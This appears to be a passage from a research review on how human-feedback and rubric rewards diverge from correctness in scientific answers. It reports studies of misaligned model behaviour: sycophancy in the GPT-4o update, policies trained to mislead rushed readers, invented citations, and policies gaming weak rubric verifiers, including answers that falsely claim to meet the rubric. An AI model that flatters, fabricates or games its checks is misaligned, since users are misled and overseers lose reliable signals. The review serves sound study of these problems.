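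The reply has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, and reading it in three minutes would require more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed. But a hurried person can still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. The reply is weaker for the shortened passages, because a policy that cannot find the answer cannot earn reward by being right more often and can only become more persuasive.

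The human results still show that a policy trained for plausibility can mislead people who have the evidence but little time to use it, though not how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Why a reward needs the evidence

The reweighting rule shows why hiding the evidence matters. Let x be the question, e the evidence and y an answer with its argument. If the reward model sees x and y but not e, training multiplies the odds of answer y₁ over answer y₂ by

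exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

The evidence appears nowhere in this expression, so the multiplier is the same whatever the evidence shows.

Suppose two trials test the same drug, and the data show that it lowers blood pressure in the first trial but not in the second. A policy given the data reports each trial correctly 70 per cent of the time. The reward model receives only the question and the report, and it gives one extra point to reports that the drug works because they include a satisfying mechanism.

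| Strength (1/β) | Correct on first trial | Correct on second trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| 3 | 98% | 10% | 54% |

With more optimisation, the policy gives the more appealing result for both trials, regardless of the data. The average approaches 50 per cent, which is what a policy would get by always giving the same answer.

A reward model that cannot see the evidence can still score correct answers higher if they tend to come with better arguments. For instance, an honest report may be more detailed and consistent than an invented one. But optimisation can remove this advantage by teaching the policy to argue equally well for wrong answers, as it did in the reading task.

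The labeller in the spring example had all the evidence on the page but did not check it, so giving labellers the data helps only if they use it.

### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether the tone of an answer affects how well people notice its errors. The researchers added hidden instructions that made models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, another marked its errors and a third rated its assertiveness. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

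Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and an instruction to sound authoritative may change more than an answer's tone. Even so, the difference between crowdworkers and careful checkers on the same answers is good evidence that the crowdworkers judged factual accuracy less well.

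Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Better answers may sound more assured, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. In a separate experiment without the change of tone, Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with ten types of error. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Training on such ratings would reward a policy more for attempting an answer than for getting it right.

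Asking people about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that belonged to a different prompt. Although told to judge the facts regardless of the request, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these replies. They seem to have formed a poor impression of the whole reply and assumed its facts were wrong too. A good impression could similarly lead people to miss errors.

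RLHF may make models more assertive, but this is less certain. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

Reward models can also favour confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low one to another. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had originally rejected the answer. This bias may come partly from the reward models rather than the human labellers, who did not compare identical answers with different confidence scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found biases towards overconfidence, length and sycophancy in five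 high-quality reward models.

An answer can mislead without sounding certain or saying anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent. In a test about products for sale, the model also used empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and "paltering" (using true statements to create a false impression) more often after RLHF. Checking only for false statements would miss some of these.

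### What happens when a model admits doubt

A policy can gain people's trust without expressing certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, showed them only the first words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. They relied on it about 90 per cent of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and almost as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

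Dropping a hedge may therefore be enough to make a policy's wrong answer more acceptable. Zhou and colleagues also examined the human comparisons used in preference training and found a bias against answers that express uncertainty. If labellers mark down "I'm not sure", training will make it rarer, even if the policy has not become more reliable.

Confident wrong answers can do lasting harm. In a 50-round game, Zhou and colleagues gave some participants five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Those participants scored lower, even in the later rounds, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy again.

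Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found a high risk of over-reliance in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models hedged more in Japanese, but bilingual participants were also more willing to ignore hedges in Japanese than in English. Of the most strongly worded answers, 15 per cent were wrong for GPT-4o and 49 per cent for a small Llama model. Both models date from 2024, so these error rates are out of date, but the findings about readers may still hold.

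Confidence has less effect on people who already know the answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and language models tried to persuade quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40 per cent more often than the models. According to the study, a confident argument may backfire when the quiz-taker knows it is wrong. Confident wording should therefore do the most harm where labellers cannot easily check the content.

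Hedging can help people reject errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner in a puzzle game had placed a piece correctly. They either read one of several kinds of message about the move or saw the board itself.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|
| Generic message | 78.3% |
| Description of the move | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 36.4% |
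| The board | 30.1% |

Hedged messages also made people better at telling correct moves from wrong ones, rather than simply making them distrust everything. A version that hedged only when a measure of uncertainty passed a fixed threshold worked less well. People accepted 50.2 per cent of wrong moves and did not become clearly better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. Hedging helps readers only if it appears in the right places, and a reward that penalises every hedge gives a policy no incentive to learn where those are.

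### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

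OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

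An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the reward from clicks scores it two points higher. If clicks have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

This is negative when w, the weight on clicks, is below a third and positive when it is above. Raising w from 30 to 40 per cent would therefore make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it.

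Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

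This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish results with each change removed in turn, or report whether the model gave more wrong answers to factual questions. The episode shows that approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's standards, but it does not show how much correctness suffers.

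Approval also depends on when people give it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that OpenAI had placed too much weight on users' immediate reactions and too little on what they would want over time. Many people may enjoy being agreed with at first but tire of it within days.

### Users and paid annotators

Users and paid annotators give different kinds of feedback. Users ask their own questions, often because they do not know the answers, and their own beliefs and feelings are involved. They have no instructions and can approve an answer with one click. Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to want an answer that agrees with them, and developers can train them and check their work. But annotators rarely learn whether an answer worked, whereas a user whose program crashes finds out quickly.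 Researchers who vote on answers in their own field, a third group, know more about the subject than most users or annotators.

The GPT-4o episode is therefore weak evidence about training on annotators' judgements. Chandna and colleagues draw a similar distinction, accepting that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice but doubting that the reading experiment shows how strongly annotators' feedback does so. The general reward in that experiment falls between users' and annotators' feedback, because Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions but compare answers as annotators do.

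Paid annotators have weaknesses too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not report the swap in 91 per cent of these cases. In a trial about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer that linked the name to Venus. The participant then saw the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and defended it as "specific and accurate".

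The result suggests that an annotator can write a sensible explanation without having judged the facts, so developers should not treat written explanations as proof that annotators checked whether an answer was correct. It does not prove that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent later showed some awareness of it.

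## Why are scientific questions especially exposed?

The experiments described so far used contest mathematics, reading tests, textbook problems and everyday questions. None of them trained a model on scientists' judgements, so the case for thinking that science is more exposed to over-optimisation begins as an argument, with five separate claims:

- Checking a scientific answer is slow and may need an experiment.
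- Few people are qualified to judge one.
- A single wrong step can ruin a long derivation without changing how it looks.
- Citations, technical language and thoroughness make an answer look expert, and they cost a language model almost nothing.
- New results lie outside the data from which a reward model learned.

Most of these factors would widen the judgement gap, because they make it harder for people to approve the right answers. The claim about new results concerns the modelling gap, and a shortage of experts could widen both gaps.

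### Answers that take weeks to check

Suppose labellers compare a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, and they pick the correct answer if they check and the wrong one otherwise. If they check 70 per cent of such pairs, as they might with short summaries, the best-fitting reward model scores the correct answer log(7/3), or 0.85, above the wrong one. If they check only 10 per cent, it scores the wrong answer log 9, or 2.2, above the correct one. The model favours the wrong answer whenever labellers check fewer than half the pairs.

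That threshold is lower if looks matter less. If labellers choose the better-looking answer only 60 per cent of the time when they don't check, the reward favours the correct answer as long as they check more than one pair in six. Even that is a lot of checking when each check means running an experiment.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much running an experiment can change experts' opinions of a research idea. In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing had rated ideas from other experts and from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had given the AI's ideas higher scores. For the new study, 43 researchers each took a randomly assigned idea, spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came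 from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

After the experiment, scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. An idea's score before the experiment was a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed most exciting beforehand tended to be among the less exciting afterwards.

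Reviewers of untested ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea had excited reviewers partly because it called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer complained that there was no human evaluation. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

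A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would have favoured ideas like the AI's, and optimisation would have produced more of them. The study covers only ideas about how to prompt language models, and the later scores are still opinions, although the reviewers had seen the results. Repeating the exercise at the scale of ordinary preference training would be impractical, because testing one idea for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's set, at 103 hours per idea, would take 3.4 million hours.

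Expertise does not seem to be a substitute for running the experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published papers and asked 25 NLP researchers which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), which is about chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be between 35 and 63 per cent.

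The experts agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than expected by chance. Because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, five people voting by coin toss would agree with it 69 per cent of the time. The researchers compare the experts' level of agreement to that between reviewers at a large AI conference.

### Too few qualified judges

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Both models receive the same 30 passages from papers, and each writes an answer with citations. The core votes came from 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The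 questions span 25 subjects, an average of about four researchers per subject.

Later votes came from the wider research community. When three of the site's creators reviewed a sample of 150 votes, they could not assess 17 because they did not know the subject. They thought 9 per cent of the other 133 were wrong. A developer who wants to audit scientific labels may need a different expert for each subject.

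On the other hand, the experts were fairly consistent. A second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's labellers on general requests. Experts who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94 per cent of the time. Scientific labels are therefore not especially noisy when qualified people supply them, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, and these questions have no answer key to check them against.

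The shortage matters most if developers replace the experts with an LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues tested such judges on SciArena-Eval, a benchmark they made from 2,000 of the votes, leaving out ties. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the same answer as the expert 65.1 per cent of the time, and the weakest 57.5 per cent. Similar judges exceed 70 per cent on general benchmarks.

Even a perfect judge could not reach 100 per cent, because the experts sometimes disagree. Suppose each expert picks the answer that most experts favour with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

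q² + (1 − q)²

which is 82 per cent when q is 0.9. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would therefore match a single expert 90 per cent of the time. To score 65.1 per cent, o3 must have picked the majority's answer about 69 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard, but it shows that disagreement between experts explains only a small part of the judge's errors.

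InstructGPT's reward models predicted a labeller's preferences about as well as a fellow labeller did, but on SciArena the best AI judge was 17 percentage points worse than a fellow expert at predicting an expert's preferences. The gap between models and people therefore looks wider for science. The comparison is a little unfair, because InstructGPT's reward models were trained on their labellers' choices, while SciArena's judges were only prompted. Those judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

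### One wrong step in a long derivation

A list of ten facts with one mistake is still nine-tenths right, but each step in a derivation usually depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can make the later steps wrong too. If every step is 98 per cent reliable, a derivation of 20 steps is free of errors 67 per cent of the time, and one of 50 steps only 36 per cent of the time.

Suppose labellers compare a correct 20-step derivation with a copy that contains one error. If they check five steps at random, they have a one-in-four chance of finding the error. If they choose at random when they find nothing, they prefer the correct version 62.5 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.51 higher. If labellers also prefer an answer with headings to the same answer without them 62.5 per cent of the time, adding headings to the wrong derivation is enough to cancel that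 difference.

But scientists can catch some errors without reading every step. A physicist can tell that the formula in answer A to the spring question is wrong without redoing the algebra, because the formula implies that friction speeds up the oscillation. Scientists can also check units and extreme cases. These checks help less when the error is a wrong numerical factor, such as a half that should be a third, because the units are still right and the result may not be absurd.

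This claim rests on arithmetic and isolated examples. The problem about the secretary's letters shows that an LLM judge can approve a solution with one false assumption, but not how often scientists would make the same mistake. The votes on SciArena can't settle the question, because more than four-fifths of them are on questions about the meaning of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems, and few answers to those would contain a long derivation.

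### How citations win votes

Readers can easily see that an answer has citations, but they have to open the sources to find out whether they support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from more than 11,000 members of the public in 136 countries, who asked their own questions and chose between two answers from models that search the web. For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

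Both this study and the SciArena study add features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. A feature's coefficient is the amount by which one unit of that feature raises an answer's score. With a coefficient of 0.285, for example, an answer one unit ahead on that feature, and otherwise equal, would win 57 per cent of the time.

| Feature | General users, Search Arena | Researchers, SciArena |
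|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

General users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. A reward model trained on their votes would get little training signal to distinguish the two, and irrelevant citations would be easier for a policy to produce. Researchers favoured supporting citations, penalised irrelevant ones, and were less influenced by length and the number of citations. This is evidence against the idea that scientific readers are easy to impress, at least when they are researchers.

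Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. SciArena's researchers judged answers about scientific papers, while many of Search Arena's users wanted recommendations, news or help with a task. SciArena also gave both models the same passages and removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Its "irrelevant" category includes citations that contradict the claim, which readers may notice more easily. The studies' units may not match exactly, so the opposite signs are more informative than the difference in size.

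Neither study is an experiment, and Miroyan and colleagues say that their analysis is correlational. Answers that make more claims may also contain more citations of every kind, and people may have preferred them for the claims rather than the citations. When three expert annotators judged 100 of Search Arena's pairs, they agreed with the users on 68 per cent of the pairs without a tie, so the votes were at least not random.

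Citations are only one sign of expertise. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes, mostly on engineering questions, to see why o3 did so well against other leading models. They found that o3 explained the cited papers in more detail, used more precise technical vocabulary, organised its answers better and covered more points. An expert would want all of these in a correct answer, but an incorrect answer can have them too. They also examined 100 cases in which both answers were poor or a leading model lost to a weaker one. Common faults included claims that conflicted with the cited papers and misused technical terms, so voters were not simply rewarding polish.

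Mathematical complexity may be a more misleading signal. Wen, Si and colleagues chose pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had performed worse, and the complexity often misled their experts. Those experts had no results to consult, while SciArena's researchers could open the cited papers.

### Do researchers want more citations or fewer?

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's pairs with more controls. Their statistical model accounts for some language models writing better answers than others, and for preferences that may vary between subjects and types of question. It also controls for an answer's length and the amount of content missing from the other answer.

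They separate the number of citations from their diversity, which they measure with the formula

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations to ten different papers have a diversity of 3.3 bits. If eight of the ten go to one paper and the other two go to one paper each, the diversity is only 0.9 bits.

Researchers slightly preferred answers with more diverse citations and answers with fewer citations. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its lead over its rival in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, and fell by 3.5 points when its lead in citation count grew by the same amount. Length had no clear effect.

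This is consistent with the slightly positive coefficient for citation count in the original analysis. Answers with more citations usually draw on more sources, which researchers like. But if two answers have equally diverse sources, the one with more citations is more likely to cite the same sources repeatedly, which may be what the researchers disliked.

A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed the same pattern with larger effects, but it has only 169 usable pairs, judged by people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while citation count lowered it by 6.5 points and mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1. Length raised it by 21.4 points, more than any citation feature. So length can sway researchers, though longer answers may also have been better in ways the analysis did not capture.

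*OmniScientist* (2025) gives a very different account. It describes a system of AI research agents and its own voting site, confusingly named ScienceArena, which invites PhD students and faculty to vote. For literature reviews, it reports that the number of citations has "an almost decisive effect on voting" when one answer has far more than the other. Answers that discussed a few important papers in depth often lost to answers with longer lists of citations.

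Both accounts may be right about their own votes. A literature review should cover a field, and the losing review in the published example had only five citations, which is too few, so preferring the longer list may have been sensible. On SciArena, both models worked from the same passages, so the gap in citation counts was probably smaller, and most questions did not ask for a survey of papers. The reanalysis is stronger evidence because it uses thousands of votes and controls for other features. *OmniScientist* gives examples but no coefficients, and its system is largely limited to AI research.

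Voters on ScienceArena did not always prefer the more complete answer either. When models reviewed a paper, voters preferred short reviews that identified the main strengths and weaknesses. In one example, they chose a review less than a quarter as long as its rival. For research ideas, voters favoured detailed experimental plans, although the AI-written plan to recruit native speakers shows that a promising detail may be dropped when the experiment is run.

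LLM judges' preferences differed from the researchers'. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four openly available models. On SciArena's pairs, all four rewarded diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork penalised extra citations far more heavily than people did, by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect for extra citations but favoured longer answers. Changing the judge could therefore change which citation habits training encourages, even if the judges agree with experts equally often.

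The judges could not open the cited papers, so Hou and colleagues tested how damaged references affected the judges' preferences. In each ResearchQA pair, the researchers altered one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Future years lowered it less than other wrong years, even though nobody could have cited a paper from the future. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the four judges. The judges responded to changes in the references but did not reliably penalise the most obvious errors.

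### References that do not exist

If a reward counts citations without checking them, a policy can earn it by inventing references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that training has this effect. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, making the hypotheses and planned analysis public before querying any model. The study used 900 questions and 12 versions of three open models, saved at successive stages of training. Each version was given the questions, which came from academic research, medicine and US federal case law. A third asked for well-known work, a third for obscure work and a third for work that does not exist.

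Before any training to act as an assistant, the models invented at least one reference in 4.8 per cent of their answers about obscure work. By the end of training, they did so in 56.7 per cent. Part of the increase occurred because the models rarely cited anything before this training. For one model, the share of answers containing a citation rose from 5 per cent to 76 per cent.

Most of the increase in the odds of an invented reference came before preference training. Across all the questions, learning to imitate example answers multiplied those odds by about 10. After preference training, they were about 17 times the starting level, and they did not change in the last stage. Preference training may have contributed, but this is not evidence that it is the main cause.

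When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented reference rose from 34 to 74 per cent in the trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the share much less, so length alone does not explain the increase. The untrained models invented fewer references when asked for citations, mainly because they cited even less. In a later analysis with 15 models, one untrained model behaved like the trained ones, so this decrease does not hold for all untrained models.

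To find out whether a careless judge would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and journals looked. The training data labelled answers from later stages of a model's training as better, and did not record whether references were real. On a different family of models, the preference model preferred the fully trained model's answer 86 per cent of the time. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference model was rewarding quantity rather than convincing detail.

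That shows how a reward could encourage fake citations, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The trained models may instead have been better at following instructions, including an instruction to cite papers they could not recall.

The percentages are uncertain. An LLM judge with web search decided whether doubtful references were real, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the references it called fake were real. One person did all the hand-checking, and partway through the study the judge became more likely to call a reference fake. These errors are too small to explain the difference between trained and untrained models.

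### Results that nobody has seen before

In 1980, a reward model trained on doctors' preferences would probably have scored "stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers" above "a bacterium causes most of them". The doctors would have agreed with that ranking, so more of their labels would not have corrected it. In most of science, new findings fit with old ones far better than the bacterial cause of ulcers did, and a model may be able to predict them from what it has learned.

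Wen, Si and colleagues tested this with the same task they gave their experts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known results and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They then tested the model on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after its knowledge cutoff. It picked the better idea 77 per cent of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, even with the search tool.

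The fine-tuned system also did better than the experts on their 45 pairs, getting 29 right to their 22. On unpublished ideas, including some from the study in which researchers spent 103 hours on each idea, it got 21 of 33 pairs right. Both samples are too small to measure its accuracy precisely, but the larger test shows that a new result can still be predictable.

Two other studies have similar findings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models were better than neuroscientists at telling a real abstract from a version with altered results, and were more often right when they were confident. Wen, Si and colleagues consider this task easier than comparing two ideas, because even a small fine-tuned model can get more than 80 per cent right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026)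 reports that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20 to 77 per cent, with some transfer to fields outside NLP. The starting figure is worse than guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to do the task at all.

The idea-comparison models learned from experimental results, not people's preferences. This suggests the type of label matters more than whether a result is new. A reward model trained on approval would learn what experts find promising, and the experts in this test found the wrong idea promising about half the time.

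Even a reward trained on results might become unreliable under optimisation. Wen, Si and colleagues used a language model to suggest shortcuts that their system might be using, such as favouring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when a shortcut pointed to the better idea and 69 per cent when it did not. A policy trained to score well on the system could learn to write ideas with the features these shortcuts favour. The researchers suggest using the system as a reward model, but they tested it only on fixed pairs of ideas.

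### Is science worse than other fields?

Naboulsi's fake-citation study allows the most direct comparison between fields. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations more in trained models than in untrained ones. The difference was 48.5 percentage points for academic questions, 48.9 for medical ones and 42.5 for legal ones. With 15 models, the figures were 41.4, 38.4 and 40.5. The increase over the course of training did not differ clearly between fields either.

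Law is not a science, so the problem seems to affect specialist fields in general. But small differences between the fields would be hard to detect, because the judge could not search the case-law database and often hit paywalls on medical papers. The study included no everyday questions, so it does not show whether the problem is worse for specialist questions than for everyday ones.

The evidence comparing science with everyday questions is indirect and mixed. LLM judges agreed with people less often on SciArena than on general benchmarks, which suggests that the modelling gap is wider in science. But researchers were less impressed by irrelevant citations than the general public was, so the judgement gap may be narrower when qualified people do the judging. Developers who can afford to have researchers judge answers may therefore face less of a problem than those who rely on ordinary labellers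 or LLM judges.

Of the five claims, the claim that checking takes a lot of time and effort has the strongest support, although the evidence comes from AI research, where an experiment takes weeks rather than years. Qualified judges are scarce, but they agree with one another fairly well. Signs of expertise that are easy to produce clearly influence general users and LLM judges, but their effect on researchers varies with the task. The claim about long derivations is so far supported only by argument, and the prediction studies are evidence against a strong version of the claim about new results.

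All of this concerns the judgements that go into a reward, not what happens when a policy trains on it. To compare fields properly, researchers could train one policy on scientific questions and another on everyday ones, using questions with known answers that are hidden from the judges. Both policies should start with the same accuracy. If science is more exposed, the gap between approval and correctness should appear earlier or grow larger in the scientific run.

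## Do rubrics keep the reward tied to correctness?

A rubric sets out in advance what earns credit, whereas a labeller can prefer an answer for its headings. In the invented rubric below for the spring question, a negative weight marks something an answer should avoid. Answer A is well presented but has the sign error, and answer B is cramped but has the right formula.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
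|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a lower frequency with friction than without | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Defines the symbols k, m and b | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Starts from the equation of motion | 2 | Met | Met |
| Says how weak the friction must be for the formula to hold | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Makes a false statement | −1 | Met | Not met |

A verifier, usually an LLM judge, marks the criteria, and developers combine the marks in slightly different ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues use

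reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

and ignore the minus signs when adding up. Answer A earns 5 points out of 10, or 0.5, and answer B earns 7, or 0.7. The rubric therefore ranks the correct answer first, which the hurried labeller did not.

A single verifier error can undo this. If the verifier overlooks the sign and credits A with a lower frequency, A's reward rises to 0.9. This is a modelling gap, because a program misapplied a standard that a person set. If the rubric's writer had made the same sign error, that would be a judgement gap, and even a perfect verifier would reward the wrong formula.

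The rubric can also be incomplete. Suppose answer C has the right formula, meets every other desired criterion and adds a page of false remarks about other oscillators. It earns 0.9, more than B, because this rubric deducts only one point for false statements, however many there are.

### Credit for things the answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both problems. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 19,806 science prompts and, separately, on 12,519 medical prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In each field they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

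On the untrained model's science answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 75.8 per cent of criteria, wrongly gave credit on 19.8 per cent and wrongly refused it on 4.4 per cent. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1 per cent, and it also gave undeserved credit more often than it refused deserved credit. Giving undeserved credit is the dangerous error, because a policy can learn to produce more of whatever earns it.

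To see whether this happened, the researchers looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training verifier now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and all three panel members reject criteria that make up 30 of it, the rate is 75 per cent. Requiring all three to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low.

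| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the science model's total score was false. It may also rise without over-optimisation. The policy writes a slightly different answer each time, so some criteria change from "not met" to "met" by chance. Once real progress stops, these chance changes make up more of the new credits.

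The panel's scores suggest that progress stopped. In the science run with the weak verifier, the panel's average reward rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250, then fluctuated and was 0.353 at step 450, a loss of less than a tenth of the gain. The weak verifier's reward kept rising.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a much larger loss in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RubricHub's science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and tested it on ResearchQA. The model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5 per cent around step 200 and fell to about 46 per cent by step 600, while the training reward stayed near 95 per cent. The two studies involve the same company and use the same weak verifier and source of rubrics, so they are not fully independent. The difference between their results suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on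 the model, the test questions and the length of training.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight sampled answers earned full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones on those prompts.

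### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit but the whole panel refused it, and sorted them by cause. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Example for the spring question |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the formula and the condition under which it holds, and the answer gives only the formula |
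| Treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the effect on frequency, and the answer says only that friction drains energy |
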